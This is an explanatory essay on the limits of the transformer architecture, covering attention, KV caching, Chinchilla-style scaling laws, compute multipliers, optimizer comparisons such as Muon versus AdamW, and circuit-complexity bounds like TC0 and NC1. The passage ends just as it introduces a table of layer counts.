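# Limits of the transformer architecture, and whether the remedies improve efficiency or change scaling

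## How a transformer works and how scaling laws describe it

A transformer is a neural network that reads text and computes, at each position, the probability of every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it or a close variant. It trains fast because it processes all positions of a text at the same time, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The design that allows this also imposes two limits. Every token goes through the same fixed number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. To generate each token, the model must also look back over a record of all the tokens before it. Researchers have proposed remedies for both limits, but they disagree on whether these save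 a constant share of the computation or make models improve faster as they grow. They mostly argue this using scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training.

### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a model receives the text "The letters in the drawer". Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in the 2017 translation model had about 37,000 tokens shared by English and German. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, which was a vector of 512 numbers in that model. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model adds a vector to each embedding to mark the token's position.

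The vector for "drawer" now enters the first layer, which consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information from one position to another. Three learned matrices multiply each token's vector and produce a query, a key and a value. The comparison with a library is loose, but it helps: the query works like a search term, the key like a catalogue entry and the value like the book. The layer takes the dot product of the query at "drawer" with the key of every token up to and including "drawer" itself, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave almost no gradient to learn from. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of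 about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. For a whole text at once, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. If "letters" gets a high score, most of what arrives at "drawer" comes from "letters", including (in a well-trained model) the fact that the subject is plural. The 2017 model ran eight such operations, or heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices.

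The feed-forward step works on each position separately. In the 2017 model, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512. It uses the same weights at every position, but each layer has its own. The attention and feed-forward steps both add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for "drawer" accumulates information from layer to layer.

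The translation model had two stacks of six layers, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation. Language models generally keep only the second stack and make it much deeper. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses LLaMA 2-13B as its worked example. That model has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "drawer" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the model handles the sentence correctly, "were" and "are" get much higher probabilities than "was". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

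### Parallel training, serial generation

The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which compute the hidden state at each position from the one before it. A recurrent network therefore cannot start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the number of steps that must happen one after another grows in proportion to the length of the text for a recurrent layer but stays constant for an attention layer.

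During training, the whole text is already available. At each position, a mask sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the position's vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. One forward pass over 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 predictions, and the training program can check each against the token that followed. The layers still run in order, but within a layer the hardware can compute all positions in parallel.

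During generation, the model cannot process all the tokens in parallel, because it must produce each one before it can predict the next. The program samples a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Without caching, this repeats the work for the entire text at every step. But the mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors of earlier ones, so the program can save their keys and values in a KV cache and run only the newest token through the layers. In each layer, it adds the new token's key and value to the cache, then compares the token's query with the cached keys to determine how much weight to give each value. According to How To Scale Your Model, caching reduces the computation needed to generate n tokens from the order of n² to n in the feed-forward steps, and from n³ to n² in attention. The model can still process the user's prompt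 in parallel, as in training.

The longest chain of dependent steps leading to one prediction has as many steps as the model has layers, however long the text is. This is because the saved keys and values in layer 20 are computed from the output of layer 19. A new token in layer 20 can therefore use what layer 19 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 30 computed there. A conclusion that forms in the top layer can reach the bottom layers at the next position only through the token that the model writes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps five objects and the task is to name where one of them ends up. The number of swaps can grow indefinitely, but the number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists place fixed-depth transformers in TC0, a class of highly parallel problems that most of them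 believe excludes the general form of this game.

The other limit is the growing key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, reports that the memory for one request grows in direct proportion to the number of tokens held, and the model has to read all of it for each new token. A recurrent network has a state of fixed size, so its thousandth token takes the same memory and computation as its tenth.

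### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Training a language model means reducing its loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

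Three other quantities matter for scaling. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the matrices. D is the number of tokens in the training run. C is the compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a simple rule ties it to the other two:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses an estimate of about 6N FLOPs per training token, where N is the number of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 2N FLOPs. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. It takes about 4N FLOPs because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the derivatives with respect to the weights and one for the derivatives with respect to the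 layer's inputs, which are needed to continue to the layer below. Generation has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOPs per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for training and 140 billion FLOPs for each generated token.

The rule is a good approximation for short texts, but it leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys, which depends on the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of that work to the rest as T/(8d) for layers of typical proportions, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the length of the token vectors. With vectors of about 8,000 numbers, the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens.

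### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) defines a scaling law as a function that relates N and D to the expected loss within one family of models, typically with the architecture, the data and everything else held constant. The paper adds that the law's form and fitted numbers may depend on the architecture.

Kaplan and colleagues established the approach for language models in 2020. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that the other two were not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. For a given N, depth and width had little effect within wide bounds. They also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73, and labs followed this advice by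 training very large models on relatively little text.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the losses with what people now call the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The coefficients A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With the published values, doubling N cuts the parameter term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by 18%.

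For a given compute budget C = 6ND, the formula can be used to find the N and D with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in three ways, and each time found that N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C. This differed from the 2020 result, they argued, because the earlier study had used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and because many of its models were very small. To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

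Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for training compute. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model on more tokens, because it needs less compute to generate each token. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 7B on 5.9 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter.

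When N and D grow at their optimal rates, both penalties shrink at the same pace and the formula reduces to L = E + k/C^γ, where k is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β). With the 2022 values, γ is about 0.15, so using ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about 30%.

The data may not determine the five numbers precisely. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the published estimates and their confidence intervals. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a later fit to the Chinchilla data that differs considerably from the original fit. The last two rows below show the results of putting Chinchilla's N and D into each version.

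| | Hoffmann and colleagues | *On the origin of neural scaling laws* |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A (parameter coefficient) | 406.4 | 477.8 |
| α (parameter exponent) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B (data coefficient) | 410.7 | 2,143.6 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of it due to limited data | 0.16 | 0.07 |

B differs by a factor of five between the two versions, but their predicted losses are nearly the same because a larger exponent offsets the larger coefficient. The versions do differ in how much of the loss more text could still remove. The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 forms and gets lower errors than the plain Chinchilla form in most of its comparisons.

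The formula still predicts loss fairly well. Merrill and colleagues fitted it to transformers of up to about a billion parameters, then predicted the loss of Olmo 3 7B to within 0.28% and the loss of the 32-billion-parameter version to within 1.69%. However, the larger error is about 0.03 nats, as big as the difference in loss they observed between Olmo 3 7B and a variant with a different layer design.

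Errors of that size matter when the formula is used to compare architectures. A new design might lower A or B, which shrinks a penalty by the same proportion at every scale, or raise α or β, which shrinks it by a larger proportion as N and D grow. Runs at a single scale are not enough to distinguish these cases, and even a fit across several scales can yield the wrong one when changes in the coefficient and exponent offset each other as easily as they do in the table.

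## Telling an efficiency gain from a change in scaling

Researchers can compare two designs by how much training compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio between the two amounts is called the compute multiplier. If a standard transformer needs 2 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach a loss that a changed model reaches with 10^20, the change has a multiplier of 2 at that loss. The multiplier may be different at lower losses, which take more compute to reach. An efficiency gain keeps the same multiplier at every scale, while a change in scaling makes the multiplier keep growing as scale increases.

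### The algebra of compute multipliers

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the loss of a compute-optimal model as

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ)

This is the single-variable formula from the previous section with a reference amount of compute, C0, added. At C = C0 the bracket equals one, so A is simply the loss above E at that point. Solving for C gives the compute that a design needs to reach a loss ℓ:

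C(ℓ) = C0 (A/(ℓ − E))^(1/γ)

The multiplier is this quantity for the baseline divided by the same quantity for the new design. Suppose that the two designs share E and γ and differ only in A. Then ℓ − E cancels, and the multiplier is

(A_old/A_new)^(1/γ)

This expression no longer contains ℓ, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. The multiplier is sensitive to A because γ is small, which makes 1/γ large. With γ = 0.15, lowering A by 5% gives a multiplier of 1.4, and lowering it by 10% gives 2.0.

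If the exponents differ, ℓ − E doesn't cancel. For two designs with equal loss at C0, the multiplier when the new design trains with compute C is

(C/C0)^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

which grows without limit as C grows. On a plot of the multiplier against compute, a lower coefficient appears as a flat line and a larger exponent as a rising one.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the efficiency gain as a function of compute and treat a published multiplier as the value of that function at one point. A gain that grows with compute doesn't necessarily mean a larger scaling exponent. For example, they count the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation of compute as a gain that grows with scale but isn't a simple change of exponent. Multiplying separate gains also doesn't reliably predict the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues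 combined several improvements over an older recurrent network, the product of the separate gains was 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

### An exponent of 0.15 against one of 0.16

The table compares three designs, with losses in nats above E. The baseline has an exponent of 0.15, and a steeper design with an exponent of 0.16 reaches the same loss at 10^20 FLOPs. The third design has the baseline's exponent and a constant twofold gain. For a realistic starting point, the example uses the loss of about 0.91 that the Chinchilla formula, with its published values, gives for a compute-optimal model at 10^20 FLOPs.

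| Training compute (FLOPs) | Baseline (0.15) | Steeper design (0.16) | Constant twofold gain | Multiplier of the steeper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.816 | 1.901 | 1.636 | 0.74 |
| 10^20 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.820 | 1.0 |
| 10^23 | 0.323 | 0.301 | 0.291 | 1.6 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 2.0 |
| 10^26 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 2.5 |

The steeper design overtakes the constant gain only near 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than 30,000 times the compute at which it drew level with the baseline. A developer whose largest run will stay below that should prefer the constant gain. (The multiplier can also be indexed by the baseline's compute, as Chen and colleagues do in their plots. The values at 10^23 and 10^26 are then 1.5 and 2.4, and the overtaking point moves to about 6.6 × 10^24.)

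Above 10^20 FLOPs, the gap in loss between the baseline and the steeper design peaks at about 0.022 nats, a little below 10^23 FLOPs. It then shrinks, even though the multiplier keeps growing, because both losses are approaching E. The forecast for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in the previous section missed by about 0.03 nats, which is more than the whole effect. The steeper design's multiplier changes by 17% over a tenfold range of compute and by 36% over a hundredfold range. Errors in tuning can easily be that large, so a small change in exponent looks much like a constant multiplier over the range that most researchers have the compute to test.

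At 10^18 FLOPs, the steeper design needs 36% more compute than the baseline, so a lab that screens ideas on small models would probably reject it.

### Changes with no finite multiplier

Both cases so far assume that the baseline would reach the same loss given enough compute, but on some tasks it may not. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow the shell game beyond some number of swaps, more training text will not help, and C(ℓ) has no solution on that task. A design that can follow the game then has an infinite multiplier. Making a new problem solvable is a different kind of improvement from reaching the same loss with less compute.

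A change can also add a new way to use compute. L(C) depends only on the compute used in training. If a model answers better when it writes out more reasoning first, its performance also depends on the compute used for each answer, which a comparison at equal training compute leaves out. It is then more useful to ask how fast performance improves with compute per answer, and how much of the total compute should go to answering.

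Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* makes a related distinction between "shifting the curve" and "shifting the paradigm". Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. By shifting the curve he means a compute multiplier from a better architecture, more efficient software or better hardware. In his illustration, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a 40% score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He writes that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He guessed that these gains together came to about 4x a year, compared with the 1.68x his team had estimated in 2020.

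By "shifting the paradigm", Amodei means changing what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023, they mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token on ever more text. In 2024, they also began to scale reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards the model for chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Spending on this stage was still small, so raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains.

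This is the view of one laboratory head, in an essay that argues for export controls on chips to China and plays down a Chinese competitor. The essay gives no data for checking the sizes of the multipliers, and he concedes that scaling-curve numbers are "a crude average that ignores a lot of details". His scheme has no separate category for a change of exponent. His illustration applies the same factor of 2 at both scores, so the gain is constant. An architecture with a larger exponent would shift his curve by a different amount at every budget, without changing what is being scaled.

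### Muon, a gain that looks constant

The best-studied recent candidate for a constant gain is an optimizer, the rule that turns the gradients from each training step into changes of the weights. Since an optimizer leaves the layers and the data alone, it makes a cleaner test than most changes of architecture. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts the step for each weight separately, according to the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. Any gradient matrix G can be factored as

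G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the gradient along each. Muon replaces G (in practice, a running average of recent gradients) with approximately UVᵀ. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become roughly 1, so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of the step. An exact factorization would be slow, and Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

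Chen and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that Muon is 40% more compute-efficient than AdamW across scales, but only one supports that number. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a multiplier of about 1.4 on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with no clear trend over that range. (A multiplier of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 40% more compute than Muon, or that Muon needs 29% less than AdamW.) The other paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, 2025), reports that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's training FLOPs, a multiplier of 1.9.

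Further measurements point to a roughly constant gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) provides the fullest test of the exponent. Its fitted exponents for AdamW and Muon are nearly identical, and Muon reaches a fixed loss with 1.55 times less compute (interval 1.49 to 1.63). *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) varies the length of training instead, and reports that Muon needs 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens over most of the range. In the same experiments, another optimizer, ADANA, shows a change in scaling. It starts behind Muon but catches up as training gets longer, because its loss falls with a larger exponent.

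The main evidence against a constant gain comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared eleven optimizers after tuning each one separately. The advantage of the best ones fell from a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. The paper's fitted laws predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that prediction is right, Muon's advantage disappears as models grow, so it is neither a constant gain nor a better exponent.

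Qiu and colleagues think such declines come from the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate. They tuned every optimizer on the 190-million-parameter model and then followed explicit rules for larger ones, such as reducing weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at each step) in proportion to the model's width. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a recipe that works for AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI had also seen Muon's gains shrink in longer runs with larger models until they added weight decay.

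Two details of Wen and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They treated the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needs adjusting with scale, and the full sweep they used to check their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters was for AdamW. This doesn't prove that their Muon runs were badly tuned, but it makes Qiu and colleagues' account the more likely one. A constant gain of 1.4 to 1.6 is a fair reading of the evidence for models of up to about a billion parameters. None of these studies includes a comparably tuned test at the scale of frontier training runs, so applying the same gain there is an extrapolation.

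### What makes the measurement hard

Part of the variation in the Muon results comes from the baseline. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW by as much as a factor of two on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe from GPT-3. That speedup is as large as the biggest gain claimed for Muon. Researchers can also underestimate a new design by training it with the old design's settings. Chen and colleagues found that one of their modified transformers lost its entire improvement in scaling exponent when they trained it with the standard transformer's recipe.

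Small errors in loss become large errors in estimated compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with an exponent as low as 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute. The problem gets worse with scale. In the 0.15 example, an error of 0.01 nats changes the multiplier by about 8% at 10^20 FLOPs and by about 23% at 10^23, because the loss is closer to E at the larger scale.

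The exponents 0.05 and 0.15 can describe the same curve, depending on whether the researcher subtracts E before fitting. At 10^20 FLOPs, the baseline in the table has a total loss of about 2.60, of which 0.91 is above E. Without the subtraction, its slope there is 0.15 × 0.91/2.60, or about 0.05. Exponents from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat E the same way.

No one observes E directly either. The previous section gave two estimates from the same Chinchilla data, 1.69 and 1.82. Suppose the true value is 1.69 and a new design has a constant multiplier of 2. A researcher who assumes 1.82 and fits runs around 10^23 FLOPs would get an exponent of 0.25 for the baseline and 0.27 for the new design, and would wrongly report a change in scaling. Around 10^20 FLOPs, the same mistake would give nearly equal exponents, 0.175 and 0.178. Chen and colleagues fit E on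 the standard transformer and use that value for every variant, which at least keeps the comparison consistent. The choice of E matters for an extrapolated multiplier but hardly affects one read off between neighbouring runs.

Training at frontier scale takes too much compute to repeat for the dozens of runs that separate tuning and fitting would require, so claims about exponents at that scale rest on extrapolation from much smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Chen and colleagues fitted their scaling laws between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, tested them with one run at about 1.2 × 10^21, and projected them to 10^25.

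Fits over narrow ranges can also contradict one another. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper slope for Muon than for SGD, the plain gradient method that preceded Adam, as the amount of data grows. Gundlach and colleagues found no difference in scaling between Adam and SGD. If AdamW and Muon also share an exponent, all three should have the same one, and the steeper slope for Muon cannot hold in general. But the experiments vary different quantities on models of different sizes, and *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) notes that an exponent is specific to a particular resource, loss and range. Muon may therefore change the exponent in some of these experiments and not in others.

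A method's saving in FLOPs can also differ from its saving in time. Qiu and colleagues count the operations in the forward and backward passes but leave out the optimizer's own work. Wen and colleagues put that overhead at under 10% per step with a good implementation, which is minor for a multiplier of 1.4 but could cancel most of a multiplier of 1.1. A new method can also save more time than its FLOP count implies. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares compute and time together on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters, and finds that Muon keeps its data efficiency when each step processes a very large batch of text, so developers can spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. The discrepancy can be larger for changes of architecture, because operations that must run one after another leave parallel hardware idle without adding to the FLOP count.

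Finally, a lower loss is only a proxy for better answers. In Wen and colleagues' longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW, but its average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98, against AdamW's 67.15. A large improvement can also barely change the loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a five-way shell game that a model can only guess. If a new design gets them all right, the average loss falls by 0.00016 nats, far too little to show up in any of the fits above.

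## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve long shell games with five objects, as assumed in the earlier sections. The argument for this comes from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem takes when a machine can do many operations in parallel.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A circuit, in this theory, is a diagram of a computation. Bits enter at one end and pass through gates that each compute a simple function, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists study families with a circuit for each length n, and ask how size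 and depth grow with n. They usually also require that a simple program can produce the circuit for any n, a condition called uniformity. Without it, a family could contain ready-made answers to problems that no program can solve.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and with added constant inputs it can test for any other threshold. Constant depth means that the circuit for a million input bits may be much wider than the one for a hundred, but not deeper.

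This is enough for counting. Parity, for example, asks whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. For every odd number k in parallel, one gate checks for at least k ones, another checks for at most k, and an AND gate combines the two. A final OR gate outputs 1 if any of these tests succeeded. The circuit has the same few levels whether n is 10 or 10 million. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which provably contains neither parity nor majority.

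In NC1, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds a constant number of levels, but each AND or OR gate has only two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1 (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*), but nobody has proved that NC1 contains anything more. Most complexity theorists believe that it does, and their candidates for problems outside TC0 are the NC1-complete problems. A problem is NC1-complete if it belongs to NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve even one NC1-complete problem, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

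### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. They assume that each number in the model has on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. That is enough to record the position of any token, but not to pack the whole text into one vector.

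The proof replaces the model with a circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the general method, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join them. Multiplying a query by a key takes constant depth, and so does the feed-forward step. Attention also has to average over n positions, and adding that many numbers in constant depth requires majority gates. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and 40 layers become a circuit about 40 times as deep as the circuit for one layer. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

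More precise arithmetic would not remove the limit. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a transformer stays in TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially with n. Real models have less precision than the theorem allows, since they use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, constant precision confines a transformer to AC0, which excludes majority. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers learn majority and apply it to longer inputs than they were trained on, so TC0 is the more useful bound at realistic lengths.

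### Five cups, a chessboard and a chain of links

With two cups, the order of the swaps doesn't matter. The ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, so tracking it is the same problem as computing parity, which is in TC0. With three cups, the order matters. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3, but the same swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2. Games with three or four cups are still in TC0, because their rearrangements break down into stages in which only counts matter. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists.

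In group theory, a set of rearrangements without such a breakdown is non-solvable, and composing a sequence from any finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning (2026)* uses this result to argue that the work grows with the sequence's length. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the five-cup game at every length, an NC1-complete problem would lie in TC0, and TC0 would equal NC1. So if the classes differ, every fixed-depth transformer fails beyond some length.

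The same structure appears in less artificial tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is NC1-complete when the input gives only the start and end squares of each move. The proof encodes rearrangements of five objects as sequences of chess moves. A notation that reveals more of the board's state can make the task easier.

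Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. It is a simple form of multi-step inference, like deciding whether A implies Z from a list of implications such as "A implies B" and "B implies C". Even when every link runs in both directions, the problem is complete for logarithmic space, the class of problems solvable with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. This class contains NC1, so a fixed-depth transformer that solved connectivity for every network would make TC0, NC1 and logarithmic space equal.

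*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without circuits. It compares a transformer to a group of machines that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds, with attention serving as the exchange. Each position may do unlimited computation between rounds. Even so, if a standard conjecture about distributed computing is true, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. The conjecture is that such machines need that many rounds to tell one large ring from two rings half the size.

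### Where attention runs into trouble

Attention is good at fetching what an earlier token already contains. If a text states that the ball is under cup 3, one attention step can retrieve this from any distance. But if the text then lists 500 swaps without restating where the ball is, no token contains its final position, so the model has to compute it. A weighted average of the swaps does not give that position, because each swap acts on the result of the ones before it.

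Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe the problem with the formula

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

where s_t is the state after token t and x_t is the token itself. Since each layer reads only the one below, a model that applies f once per token has to compute s_t at least one layer higher than s_{t−1}. The state moves up with every update until no layers remain, and it becomes hard to use well before that.

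Mozer and colleagues' main example is a dialogue about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When a user asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted "bank" as a riverbank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, its answer was that this was highly likely. They explain the error with an earlier study of a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, in which the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and came to represent a riverbank only in the upper ones. In their diagram, this happens in the sixth layer, so the first five layers process later tokens without the resolved meaning and rely on the usual association between banks and ATMs.

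This is suggestive, but the dialogue and the measurement come from different models. Gemini sometimes answered correctly, and newer models make this error much less often. Another of their examples fits the explanation poorly. Gemini 3 Thinking picked 42 as a secret number in its written reasoning, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. A shortage of layers is an unlikely cause, because attention could retrieve the number from the text.

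### The price of parallelism

The parallelism that lets transformers train quickly also confines them to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate, without proof, that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. They also suggest that the limits could help if they steer training towards useful solutions, but they give no evidence for this. The trade-off still leaves room for more expressive parallel architectures, since problems in NC1 are themselves highly parallel, and some linear recurrent layers can go beyond TC0 and still train in parallel.

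In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial steps and not only more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently. On this view, the scaling laws in the first section are incomplete because they count compute as a single number of FLOPs, whether it goes into width or depth.

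The hypothesis concerns harder problems than the shell game. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial only if it lies outside TC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows as some power of log n. The five-cup game needs only logarithmic depth, so by their definition it is a parallel problem, even though probably no fixed-depth transformer can solve it.

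The clearest example of a serial problem in "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" is a cellular automaton called Rule 110, a row of cells that change in steps according to eight simple rules. It can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for predicting it would also be a shortcut for running programs. The paper proposes that mathematical question answering is inherently serial too, but does not prove it. It also acknowledges that parallel methods may handle most of the cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Both points matter a lot for language models, because ordinary text seldom involves the worst case.

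Parallelism also makes some problems easier. Sanford and colleagues studied a task in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. A transformer can do this with a number of layers proportional to log k, and transformers learned to do so in training. Recurrent models cannot do it efficiently because they would have to be too large. An architecture that replaces attention with recurrence would therefore gain some abilities but lose others.

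### How much depth is enough

The order of the swaps is fixed, but a model can group them in any way. It can combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4 and so on in parallel, then keep combining the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out this method for every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. The five-cup game fits this description, with one state for each of the 120 arrangements. The construction in their proof needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for strings of up to n symbols (the brackets mean rounding up), so doubling the maximum length adds only four layers.

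For graph connectivity, the model repeatedly doubles the length of the paths it has checked. Once it has computed which pairs of points are at most four links apart, it can find all pairs at most eight apart by checking whether some third point lies within four links of both. The whole procedure takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n points. It also requires n³ blank tokens after the input so that the model can check every combination of three points in parallel. The table applies both formulas.

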